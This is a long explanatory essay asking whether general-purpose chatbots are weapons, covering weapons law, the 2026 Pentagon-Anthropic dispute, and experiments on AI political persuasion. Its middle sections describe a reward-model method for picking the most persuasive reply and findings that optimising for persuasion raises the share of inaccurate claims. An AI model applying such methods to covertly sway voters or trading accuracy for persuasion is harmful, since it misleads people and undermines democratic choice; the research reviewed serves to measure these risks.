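# Can a general-purpose chatbot be a weapon, and what power would it give?

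## What would make a chatbot a weapon?

A general-purpose chatbot is a computer program that holds a written conversation on almost any subject. Well-known examples are ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, and Claude, from its rival Anthropic. Since 2019 researchers, companies and governments have argued about how dangerous such programs are, and many of them have used the language of arms control. Calling a chatbot a weapon matters because governments license weapons, forbid their export and keep the strongest ones for their own armies, and the public accepts restrictions on rifles that it would not accept on word processors. But people mean different things when they call a chatbot a weapon, and that alone often leads the two sides to misunderstand each other.

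### Language models, chatbots and agents

A general-purpose chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to respond to text with more text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced an early model called GPT-2, described a system trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. Given the start of a sentence, such a model computes how likely each possible next word is. The surrounding software picks a likely word, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Repeating these steps can extend a few words into a page.

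A raw model of this kind may continue a question with three more questions, because text on the internet often does. Developers therefore train it further, a step called post-training, so that it answers what the user asked and refuses certain requests. Some developers also publish the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. Anyone with the hardware can then run such an open-weight model and modify it, including which requests it refuses.

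A chatbot is a language model that a company offers as a conversation partner. It affects the world only through what people do with its words. An agent is a language model with tools. The model writes a request in an agreed format, for instance to run code or send a message. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, which the model uses to produce its next request. This repeats until the job is done or somebody stops it. The same model can run in both a chatbot and an agent, with different software around it.

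Whether either product is dangerous depends on what power it gives and to whom. Power here means the ability to bring about outcomes that others would resist or would not have chosen.

The persuasion view is that language models are dangerous mainly because they can change minds or fake public support. Elections, markets and armies all depend on what people believe and on what they think everyone else believes. A program that can write fluent arguments at almost no cost, tailor them to each reader and write as any number of invented people could change both kinds of belief. It could do this harm with text alone, without using other tools. If this view is right, a small group with a good model could gain far more influence than its resources would otherwise allow.

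According to the capital view, power comes from capital rather than intelligence, so a capable model mostly serves those who already have capital. Capital here means money and productive property, including data centres, media channels and user bases, but not legal authority or public trust. An argument needs an audience, which costs money to reach, a plan needs staff, and an order needs someone to enforce it. Without these, a person with a brilliant text generator can produce text but can't do much with it. People who hold this view may still think AI is harmful, but they expect the harm, like the profit, to come from firms and states that were already powerful.

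### Three tests, and what lawyers use instead

Most uses of the word "weapon" rest on one of three tests. Under the design test, a thing is a weapon if its makers intended it to hurt people or destroy property. Under the direct-harm test, it is a weapon if its holder can do damage with it without first having to persuade or instruct another person. Under the advantage test, it is a weapon if having it lets someone coerce others because they would lose too much by resisting.

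The law of armed conflict has no single definition of a weapon. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges member states to check whether international law would forbid the use of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" that they study, develop or acquire, but the drafters left those words undefined. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, 2006), written for the International Committee of the Red Cross, collects the definitions that states wrote for themselves. Belgium's covers munitions and other things "designed to put out of combat persons and/or materiel", which is the design test. A working group in the US Defense Department proposed a definition that combined design with direct harm. It was based on the "intended effect" of injuring, damaging or disabling, and it limited a weapon system to components that directly injure or damage. Norway's covers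 whatever is "particularly suited for use in combat", regardless of its maker's intent. Australia's comes closest to the advantage test because it includes instruments of combat used to "defeat or threaten", and a person can threaten with a weapon without firing it.

According to Buchan's *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026), lawyers now widely accept that a weapon is an instrument for conducting attacks, and that attacks are acts of violence against an adversary. Some states, including France, Germany and Japan, also count damage to data or to the working of computer systems, so for them hostile software can be a weapon. Equipment that is not a weapon is still a "means of warfare" if it has a direct impact on a force's offensive capability. Buchan puts Israel's Lavender system in this category because, although it only marks people as possible targets for human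 analysts to vet, its advice helps determine whom to strike. Software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate is neither a weapon nor a means of warfare.

The same chatbot could be a means of warfare when a targeting cell uses it and office equipment when staff next door use it. Persuasion would not count as an attack, because an attack requires violence and a leaflet is not violent, however well written. According to the Red Cross guide, a state reviewing a device has to judge it by its normal or expected use and does not have to foresee every misuse, since almost anything in an arsenal can be misused. By that standard, the possibility that a criminal might ask a chatbot for help is a poor reason to call it a weapon, though it may be an excellent reason to regulate it.

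Export law is broader, because its dual-use rules cover goods, software and technical knowledge with both civil and military uses. The officials who apply these rules are in effect using an advantage test between states, since they care less about the maker's intentions than about what a foreign army or weapons programme could gain. Until 1996, for example, the US government kept strong encryption software on its munitions list, alongside tanks and missiles, although encrypting a message hurts nobody. It then moved commercial encryption products to the dual-use list. In January 2025 the Commerce Department extended that list to the parameters of the most advanced closed AI models. In May, before companies had to comply, it announced that it would withdraw the rule.

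Set side by side, five familiar and less familiar objects come out like this:

| | Designed to harm? | Harms directly? | Gives a coercive advantage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle | Yes | Yes | Over unarmed people, not over an army |
| Car | No | Yes, if someone drives it at people | Hardly any, since most people can get one |
| Encryption program | No | No | Little; it mainly protects its user from the power of others |
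| Chatbot | No | No, people have to act on its words | Disputed |
| Agent | Usually not | Yes, if its tools reach something it can damage | Disputed; depends on the tools and on who else has them |

Direct harm alone cannot settle whether something is a weapon. A driver can kill a crowd with a car, yet buying one does not require a weapons licence. Encryption fails the tests of design and direct harm, but a government still treated it as a munition for decades. If someone retrains an open-weight chatbot purely to write scams, the modified copy is built for harm and passes the design test, although the general-purpose original does not. Whether the original counts as a weapon depends on the table's last column, where the persuasion view and the capital view disagree.

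### From GPT-2 to the Pentagon

The idea that a text generator might be too dangerous to release reached the public in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only a much smaller version, citing worries about malicious applications. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the company released four sizes of the model over nine months, each with more parameters than the last, and studied possible harms with outside partners between releases. The practice became known as staged release.

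In 2019, people feared cheap, convincing text. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, described the worry as one about "turbocharged disinformation campaigns". It thought the risk was worth discussing but that OpenAI had handled the announcement badly, hinting at dangers without backing them up. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an essay that pressed the company to publish the model, named spam and fake news as the feared uses and noted a flurry of headlines about research "too dangerous to release". The weapon claim therefore began as a form of the persuasion view, and it rested on a demonstration of fluent writing that nobody had yet shown to persuade anyone.

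Anthropic signed a contract with the Pentagon in the summer of 2025. According to Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, the contract originally bound the military to the company's ordinary usage policy, and in January 2026 the Pentagon asked to replace that with "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted to keep excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and kill targets without a human in the loop. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the dates that follow from a court opinion. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until the 27th. Amodei refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered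 Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days.

Officials had never before applied the label to a domestic firm, only to companies with ties to foreign adversaries, such as China's Huawei. Hegseth also declared on the social network X that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. If that ban had stood, it might have cut the company off from the cloud providers that run its models.

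The courts have since split. In August 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of two parallel designations as unlawful retaliation. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Lin found no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products. Lin also blocked the order to contractors. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on a different law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic puts its lost business in the billions of dollars. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued on 20 November that the court would probably agree,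 because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three earlier cases.

Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the majority found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform functions the military considered necessary. This concern is unusual in this debate because the judges did not treat Claude as a weapon in the wrong hands. An army that builds a tool into its work gives some power to whoever can alter the tool, whether or not the tool is persuasive.

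### The nuclear analogy

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology business newsletter Stratechery, published the most influential interpretation of the dispute within days. His article *Anthropic and Alignment* starts from international relations. Thompson argues that only states can enforce international law, so what counts is the capacity to use force. A few capabilities, such as nuclear weapons, change what even the strongest state can do. The United States could bomb Iran, which had no nuclear weapon, but it cannot treat North Korea the same way because North Korea has them. If AI is that kind of capability, Thompson argues, a company that builds it and reserves the right to say how it may be used is building a power base that could rival the US military. No state will tolerate such an independent power on its own soil, so either the company accepts a subordinate place or the government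 destroys it or removes its leader.

Thompson's argument is conditional. He took its premise from Amodei, who in January 2026 had compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson said that current models "obviously" do not rival the military, and he was describing where Amodei's forecasts would lead. He also does not object to private firms making weapons. They already build missiles, but they do not decide where the missiles go.

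*The Non-Proliferation Trap*, from the Indian policy institute Takshashila, describes a further irony. The leading AI companies spent years comparing their products to nuclear weapons to argue for controls, with themselves as the responsible stewards. They then met a government that accepted the comparison but rejected them as stewards. Other readers disagreed about what sort of argument Thompson had made. Gruber (2026), a technology blogger, read it as a case against rule by corporations and quoted the journalist Nilay Patel, who had called it "a full-throated case for fascism".

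Noah Smith, an economics blogger and a friend of Amodei's, sided with Thompson. His Noahpinion post *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* bases the argument on the state's monopoly on force. Americans may own a gun, but not a nuclear bomb or a tank with a working main gun. One bomb would not defeat the US military, but it would give its owner local superiority, because the army could not stop him from destroying a city of his choice. He concludes that if frontier AI is heading for that level of power, a state that left it in private hands would no longer be in charge.

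Smith then distinguishes chatbots from agents. When AI was "just a chatbot", he writes, it could teach people to do bad things or try to talk them into it, but it could not act, so it made no sense to think of the AI itself as a weapon. Agents, which had become reliable in the months before he wrote in March 2026, can take the steps themselves. His examples range from cyberattacks to a teenager who sets an agent to obtain a lethal virus. He asks why nobody regulates agents like guns and gives two answers. The first is that agents are beneficial, as cars are, and a country that regulated cars like guns would wreck its economy. The second, which he suspected was the real reason, is that nobody had used an agent as a weapon by then.

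Smith is applying the direct-harm test above, and on that test he is right, because a chatbot needs a willing person to act on what it says, while an agent can often do without one. But the distinction is a weaker guide to danger. Smith quotes an essay by Amodei which argues that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, that the people with the motive have mostly lacked the ability, and that a "genius in everyone's pocket" could supply it. That genius would only have to give advice. A would-be attacker who lacks good instructions can get most of what he is missing from a chatbot, but one who lacks a laboratory may not get it even from an agent with an email account. A chatbot that swung an election would also have changed who governs without taking any physical action.

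### Two replies

The technology columnist M.G. Siegler argues in *AI Am Become Death* that people should stop comparing AI to nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon has one purpose, to destroy, or two if deterrence counts. AI has good uses as well as bad ones, as even those who fear it most admit. Siegler also points out that Amodei's remark compares the chips to the bomb, although AI is what people make with the chips. He argues that anyone who takes the comparison seriously should also want the state to take over production, which he says no one serious proposes.

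This is a sound objection to the word "weapon" if the word implies a harmful purpose, but it does much less to weaken Thompson's argument, which never mentions purpose. Oil and steel have many peaceful uses, and states have fought over both because of what an enemy could do with them. Evidence that AI does not shift the balance of power, or that no single firm can withhold it, would weaken Thompson's argument. The dispute provides some evidence that no single firm can, since OpenAI announced an agreement for classified use of its own models on the same Friday that the government broke with Anthropic. A bomb gives leverage because so few have one, and a firm has much less leverage when a competitor will sell a similar service the same day. Anthropic probably still had some leverage, though. Alexander had heard that Claude was the only advanced model then built into classified systems, and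 the Pentagon gave itself up to six months to remove it.

Rob Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who has called for more government oversight of AI for years, makes two separate points against Thompson. One is about the step from prediction to approval. That a powerful state will probably crush a company which defies it may be true, but it does not follow that the state acts acceptably, or that the company is wrong to resist. Thompson's essay does slide between the two, most visibly where it repeats that might makes right. The prediction survives this criticism and the advice to Anthropic does not, at least not without some further reason why the company ought to yield. (Palmer Luckey, the founder of the arms maker Anduril, offered one: elected leaders, and not executives, should decide how the military operates. Wiblin's answer is that a democracy also lets people decline work they object to.)

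Wiblin also argues that the government did not act as if it believed private firms were building something like nuclear weapons. A government that believed this would worry about all of those firms. It would want rules against careless builders and against designs leaking to China, bring legislation to Congress, and try to keep the researchers on its side. The Pentagon punished one supplier, Anthropic, over contract terms. By Wiblin's account, it then accepted from OpenAI the same conditions for ending the contract that it had called intolerable from Anthropic. Siegler guesses that the Pentagon acted as it did because the two sides could not stand each other.

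This seems the stronger of Wiblin's two points, although it doesn't refute Thompson's conditional. If officials did not believe that AI was like the bomb, their conduct in 2026 is little evidence of what they would do if they came to believe it. So the dispute doesn't prove that AI already confers power on that scale. It does show, more narrowly, that one of the best-funded companies in the industry, with a product the military was using, could not stop an official from doing it what it estimated to be billions of dollars of harm. Any protection it got came from a judge. Legal authority decided the outcome, rather than persuasion or capital, so any account of who gains from AI has to treat legal authority and capital separately.

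### The kinds of power in question

The nuclear analogy treats "power" as one quantity that AI either has or lacks. The things people fear from language models, or hope to get from them, are more various:

- changing minds, by moving what a person believes or intends to do through conversation or written argument;
- faking support, or astroturfing, which means making a campaign run by a few look like spontaneous backing from many;
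- controlling advice, a power that lies less with the user than with whoever trains the model, since that company shapes what millions of people hear when they ask it a question;
- technical harm, such as help with hacking or with dangerous biology, where the quantity to measure is uplift, meaning how much better people do with a model than with the tools they already had;
- labour that can be turned into money, from ordinary paid work that a model does cheaply, and money in turn buys audiences, staff and computing power.

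## How far can a chatbot change the mind of someone who talks to it?

Several people predicted that chatbots would be powerful persuaders years before anyone measured how persuasive they were. Later experiments supported some of their reasoning and cast doubt on the rest.

### Predictions before the evidence

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI risk, made an early case that chatbots could be persuasive in *Persuasion Tools* (2020). He imagined companies training chatbots to keep millions of daily users talking, then retraining them to convince those users that a certain government was good or a certain conspiracy theory false. The chatbots might learn from millions of conversations which argument works on whom. Human campaigners rarely learn this exactly, because each of them talks to too few people. In Kokotajlo's invented example, a sequence of awkward questions and sympathetic noises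 raises the chance of agreement from 10% to 50% in one demographic group. Still, he expected the technology to progress slowly, defences to improve alongside it, and societies to become moderately worse at reasoning together.

In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Beth Barnes, another AI safety researcher, was more sceptical that short conversations could change people's minds. She argued that people who were easy to manipulate would have fared badly over human evolution, so there should be no simple trick for talking a stranger into things. The measured effects of canvassing and propaganda are small. She worried more about long relationships. Friends and partners probably shape a person's views far more than adverts do, and although no campaign can provide every voter with a friend, an AI companion could spend that much time with each of them. In what she called "very made-up numbers", Barnes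 gave a 30% chance that a companion as influential as a fairly charismatic, opinionated partner would be technically possible at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans. She gave a 15% chance to a more persuasive AI, one that half the people who talked to it would trust above other sources for days, even after a warning that it might lie.

In an October 2023 social media post that the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". He did not say how anyone would recognise such persuasion. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he said he was more worried about AI that persuades people by accident than about AI that sets out to take over.

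Early experiments gave little support to the more dramatic predictions. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write political messages tailored to individual readers. The messages persuaded people, but there was no statistically detectable difference between tailored and untailored ones. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) tested both tailored and interactive messages and found neither clearly more persuasive than a generic text.

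### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which *Science* published in December 2025, worked on a much larger scale. Between December 2024 and May 2025 they recruited 42,357 British adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. (The abstract gives 76,977 participants, but that figure adds together the samples of three studies, and many people joined more than one.)

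Each participant rated their agreement with statements about one of 707 political issues on a scale from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models for two to ten turns, and then rated the statements again. The researchers told the model which position to defend and gave it one of eight instructions at random, such as to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values or present facts. A control group chatted about something harmless, like cats and dogs. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards. An effect of 9 points means that the average rating shifted by 9 points on the 100-point scale, not that 9% of people changed sides.

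Averaged over all conditions, a conversation moved people 9.4 points. The researchers then varied one thing at a time, and these were the gains:

| Change | Extra effect, in points | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 with GPT-4o, 3.6 with GPT-4.5 | 6.1 and 6.9 |
| Ten times more computing in training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.5 | 8.6 |
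| Reward model added to open-weight models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Reward model added to commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The finding that conversation persuades people more than a 200-word message contradicts the results of Argyle and colleagues, whose studies were smaller. The advantage may come partly from the number of arguments. Participants talked with the chatbot for nine minutes on average, much longer than it takes to read 200 words, so it had room for many more arguments. Campaigners may not care why conversation works better, since a chatbot, unlike a leaflet, can hold a nine-minute conversation.

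The researchers also contacted people from the first study a month after they had talked to GPT-4o, and found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. Most of the shift had faded, but enough lasted that it is hard to attribute all of it to politeness towards the experimenters.

More computing power makes models more persuasive, but only slowly. Among models that the researchers had post-trained identically, each tenfold increase in computing added about 1.8 points, close to the 1.6 for all models together. Among commercial models, which their developers had post-trained in different and secret ways, the relationship was too weak to detect. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were both probably much larger. In seven months, OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o added more than the 3.2 points that the researchers would expect from a hundredfold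 increase in computing. These results suggest that owning the most chips is not enough to produce the most persuasive model. Capital could still bring influence, because the firms that know how to post-train a frontier model are mostly the ones with the most chips.

Personalisation increased the chatbot's persuasiveness less than people had feared. The researchers tried giving the chatbot a person's initial opinion and reasons, training it on conversations that included such details, and using age, party and other traits to select its replies. Each method added less than one point. Much the same arguments seem to work on most people, so software has less to learn about which argument works on which kind of person than Kokotajlo expected. He was right, though, about the value of learning from large numbers of conversations.

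### How software picks the most persuasive reply

The method that learned most usefully from past conversations relies on a reward model, a second language model that scores possible replies. It works like this:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations from their first study, for which they knew how far each person's opinion had moved by the end.
2. They cut every conversation into partial ones (the first turn, the first two turns and so on) and trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict the final effect from each part. To stop it from latching on to accidents in the data, they also had it predict other things, such as the person's next message.
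3. In a new conversation, the chatbot writes 12 candidate replies to each message, or 20 in the third study.
4. The reward model scores every candidate. The software sends the one with the highest score, and the participant never sees the others.

A simple calculation shows why choosing the highest-scoring reply helps. Suppose the persuasiveness of the candidate replies follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With a perfect scorer, the expected gain over an average reply is about 1.6σ with 12 candidates and 1.9σ with 20. If the scores have a correlation of ρ, below 1, with true persuasiveness, the expected gain with 12 candidates falls to about 1.6ρσ. Going from 12 candidates to 20 therefore adds little, while the variety among them matters a lot. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that commercial models gained less because their replies were more alike, so the best differed less from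 the rest. Training the open-weight models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, by contrast, added almost nothing.

The reward model had its most striking effect on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight Meta model small enough to run on a good laptop. Hackenburg and colleagues used it to raise Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching or exceeding that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They conclude that groups with little computing power could build highly persuasive chatbots and bypass whatever safeguards the large companies put on theirs.

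That conclusion needs a qualification, because a fine-tuned GPT-4o, running on OpenAI's servers, chose every line the laptop-sized model sent. The team also needed tens of thousands of conversations with people who had reported their opinions before and after. Someone could train an open-weight model to choose the lines instead, but would still have to collect the data or get somebody else's. Barnes had foreseen roughly this method: pay people to chat, ask what they now think and train on the answers. She calculated that $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute chats at $20 an hour. Hackenburg and colleagues got a measurable gain from about one five-hundredth of that number, so a well-funded campaign or an intelligence service could probably get the data, and perhaps a much smaller group could too, but a hobbyist would struggle to.

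### The cost in accuracy

The most persuasive chatbots made the most factual claims. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions.

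The researchers used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of all 466,769 claims. On a sample of messages, its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not, but most of the changes that made the chatbots more persuasive also lowered this share. The instruction to use facts cut the newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The update that made GPT-4o much more persuasive also lowered the share by more than 12 points. Using the reward model with the open-weight chatbots lowered it less, by about two points.

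In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, David Rand, a senior author of the study, explained the pattern by saying that a chatbot that has used up the accurate evidence for its side "has to start grasping at straws". The data fit this explanation better than the idea that lies persuade people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make facts up, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. For a given total number of claims, conditions with more false ones were never reliably more persuasive, and in two of the four datasets they were less so. An honest campaign therefore loses less persuasive power than one might fear, if it has enough true things to say.

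The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the best model, instruction, training and personal information. They used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive, then measured their effect. These conversations shifted opinions by an average of 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims were inaccurate, nearly double the usual rate. Participants received an average of 22.5 claims in a few minutes, far too many for most people to check. That suits an operator with no reputation to lose, but a political party would risk opponents saving the transcript and using the false claims against it.

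### Real candidates and real elections

People had no settled view on many of the 707 issues. *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested a harder case, the choice between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. Before the 2024 presidential election, 2,306 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one of the two candidates. Participants placed themselves between the candidates on a 0-to-100 scale before and after the conversation.

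*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary by two political scientists who had refereed the paper, reports that the conversations moved voters two or three points towards the chatbot's candidate. Voters who opposed that candidate moved more than supporters did. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) gives a shift of 3.9 points for likely Trump voters after about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot. About a third of the overall effect remained after 41 days. Rand called the shift "not a huge effect", though larger than campaign adverts usually produce.

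The effects were larger elsewhere. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland around the 2025 national elections, and Scientific American describes those results as even more striking. The largest shifts were among 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Their support moved by 10 to 23 points, depending on the subgroup, although some subgroups were small (one had 99 people).

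By then, most Americans had been hearing about Trump for nine years, while few people in Massachusetts had probably thought much about psychedelics policy. That would explain the gap between 3 points and 10 or more. It also suggests that a persuasive chatbot would have more effect on referendums, local contests and obscure regulations than on a presidential race. These decisions attract less attention, but some are worth a lot of money to the people they affect.

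Lin and colleagues also found that chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, across countries and models, even though they were instructed to stick to facts. Vargiu and Nai suggest that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what the models have learned.

### Chatbots against campaign adverts

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 participants in total, the first of which compared chatbots directly with campaign adverts. Lin and colleagues made this comparison only indirectly, using figures from older research, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not make it.

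In August 2025 Chen and colleagues showed some people a 30-to-60-second video of an advocate arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Others chatted with one of four models that argued for the same policy, and a placebo group watched something unrelated. The video raised support by 13.5 points and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. These points are not the same measure as Hackenburg and colleagues' points, because Chen and colleagues counted the people who expressed any support. A rise of 20.3 therefore means roughly one extra supporter for every five people who chatted.

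On a second issue, a higher minimum wage, a fault meant that participants saw a blank page instead of the video advert. Chen and colleagues therefore used the advert's effect from an earlier experiment, which fell from 9.7 points to 5.9 when they adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. The chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, larger than either figure. The immigration result is more reliable, because the same experiment measured the effects of both the chatbots and the video advert.

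In the earlier experiment, which all three had worked on with others in 2025, the chatbot and the advert tied. That chatbot ran on Claude 3.5, an older model. Chen and colleagues attribute the change to the new generation of models. This is the obvious explanation, but they inferred it by comparing separate studies and did not run the old model alongside the new ones. More capable models were also not always more persuasive. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored about twice as high at launch as OpenAI's o3 on a well-known expert exam, but it was the least persuasive model overall in both of their experiments. Post-training probably matters too, as it did for the two versions of GPT-4o.

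The comparison also slightly favours the chatbots. They wrote 614 words in the median conversation, which takes longer to read than the video takes to watch. An advert that held people's attention for as long might have closed some of the gap.

In November 2025 the team tested newer models on people who disagreed with the position the chatbot defended. Relative to the placebo group, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7% of them, GPT-5 15.6%, Gemini 3 14.7% and Grok 4 11.8%. In thousands of conversations, a chatbot refused only once, when Claude insisted on setting out both sides. Developers have trained these chatbots to refuse many kinds of request, but evidently not requests for one-sided political argument.

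Chen and colleagues also told the chatbots to rely on facts, an instruction that had worked well for Hackenburg's team. This time it brought no overall gain. It seemed to help Claude and Grok, but with GPT-5 the effect dropped from 20.4 points to 11.0. Messages that urged people to do something, such as sign a petition, were associated with larger changes of opinion, while explicit sources and numbers were not. The study didn't assign these tactics at random, so the chatbots may have made more calls to action when people were already changing their minds. Still, the link between facts and persuasion now looks less general than it did in 2025 and seems to depend on the model.

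### From a changed answer to power

Lisa Argyle, who led the earlier study with the null result, reviewed the two December 2025 studies in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (*Science*, 2025) and judged AI "effectively—although not extraordinarily—persuasive". That seems right for the people in the experiments. Whether this persuasiveness amounts to power depends on several things the experiments held fixed or left out.

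Everybody in these experiments had agreed to take part in a study, usually for money. In the British experiments, people could leave after two turns and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average, which suggests they didn't find the conversations very tedious. But they had already sat down to do a task, whereas a voter at home has to choose a political argument with a machine over everything else on the same screen. In a report that *Nature* published with Lin and colleagues' paper, a referee made the related objection that people who choose to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to new arguments than those who don't. On the other hand, the participants in that study knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). A covert chatbot might be more persuasive because it would not put people on their guard.

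The adverts in these studies give a rough idea of how much the experimental setting inflates the results. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a video of a minute or less raised support for a policy by 13.5 points. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising outside the laboratory shifts vote choices by less than one point. Policy support and vote choice are different measures, so these figures can't show exactly how much the effect shrinks. But there is no obvious reason why the effect of chatbots wouldn't shrink too, so the ratio between the effects of chatbots and adverts (about 1.5 to 1 on immigration) is a better guide than either absolute number.

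All three studies also recorded what people said, and none measured turnout, donations or votes. Another referee pointed out that a Trump supporter who moves from 100 to 98 has conceded almost nothing, and asked how many people had crossed the midpoint. Chen and colleagues partly meet this objection by counting supporters, but they asked people immediately after the conversation and did not follow up a month later.

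Participants also heard only one side, from one chatbot, with nobody to answer it. In a campaign, both sides can use the same tools, and Lin and colleagues showed that the method works for both Harris and Trump. A crude formula estimates the shift in average opinion. If a share r of voters talk to one side's chatbot, its immediate effect on them is e, and a fraction d of that effect lasts until polling day, average opinion moves by r × e × d. For example, if 2% of voters talk to a chatbot that moves them 3 points, and a third of this lasts, the average moves by 0.02 points. If the other side also uses a chatbot, the net shift is d × (r₁e₁ − r₂e₂), assuming that the effects add up and fade at the same rate.

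When the two chatbots are equally persuasive, the advantage depends only on reach, as the capital view would predict. But a side whose chatbot moves people by 15.9 points, as the tuned version does, needs only about 60% as many conversations for the same effect as a side whose chatbot moves them by the average 9.4. Better persuasion can therefore make up for a smaller audience, but not for having almost no audience. Hackenburg and colleagues call people's willingness to sit through such conversations perhaps the most important constraint on AI persuasion.

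These experiments do not rule out the possibility that worried Barnes most, a companion that changes someone's mind by talking to them every day for months. The longest of them consisted of one or two conversations and a follow-up survey. The effects could be far larger than anything in the table above if they build up over repeated conversations, or smaller if people tire of a chatbot that keeps returning to politics. Either way, the owner of a companion that people already talk to every day would have an audience, which anyone else would first have to find.

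## What does it cost to reach enough people to matter?

The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). People first have to receive a message, which means coming across it and paying enough attention to take it in. Then they accept or reject it. The chance that a message changes someone's mind is the product of the two:

chance of change = chance of receiving × chance of accepting once received

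Zaller also argued that people who are more likely to receive a political message are often less likely to accept it. Those who follow politics closely receive most messages but know enough to reject the ones that clash with their views, while those who ignore politics might accept more but receive few. The voters a chatbot could most easily persuade may therefore be among the least likely to start talking to it about politics.

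Laboratory studies, including the online experiments on chatbots, measure only how well a message persuades people who receive it, because the researchers pay participants to sit through it. A campaign also has to pay to get people's attention.

### The price of a conversation

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to put a price on both steps. Theirs is the earlier study in which a chatbot and a video tied. Each raised support for lower college fees for illegal immigrants by about 13 points at first and by about 5 points five weeks later. The team treated the 5 points as the lasting effect, so a campaign needs 20 conversations to gain one lasting supporter. The cost per vote is then the cost of a conversation divided by 0.05. ("Vote" is the team's word. They measured support for a policy, and nobody cast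 a ballot.)

To find out what a conversation costs, they tried to recruit people in two ways on Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, and worked out the price of a third way, through the survey site Prolific:

| Method | Spending on recruitment | Conversations | Cost per conversation | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta adverts, no reward | $199.74 | 55 | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta adverts offering $1 | $96.35 on adverts, $168 on gift cards | 102 | $2.64 | $53 |
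| Prolific | Participants' pay and the site's fees | Not a separate trial | $2.39 | $48 |

Computing made up about $0.05 of each conversation's cost, and the rest paid for people's attention. If computing were free, the cost per vote would fall by only one dollar. A more persuasive model would lower the cost more, since a lasting effect of 10 points instead of 5 would halve every figure in the last column.

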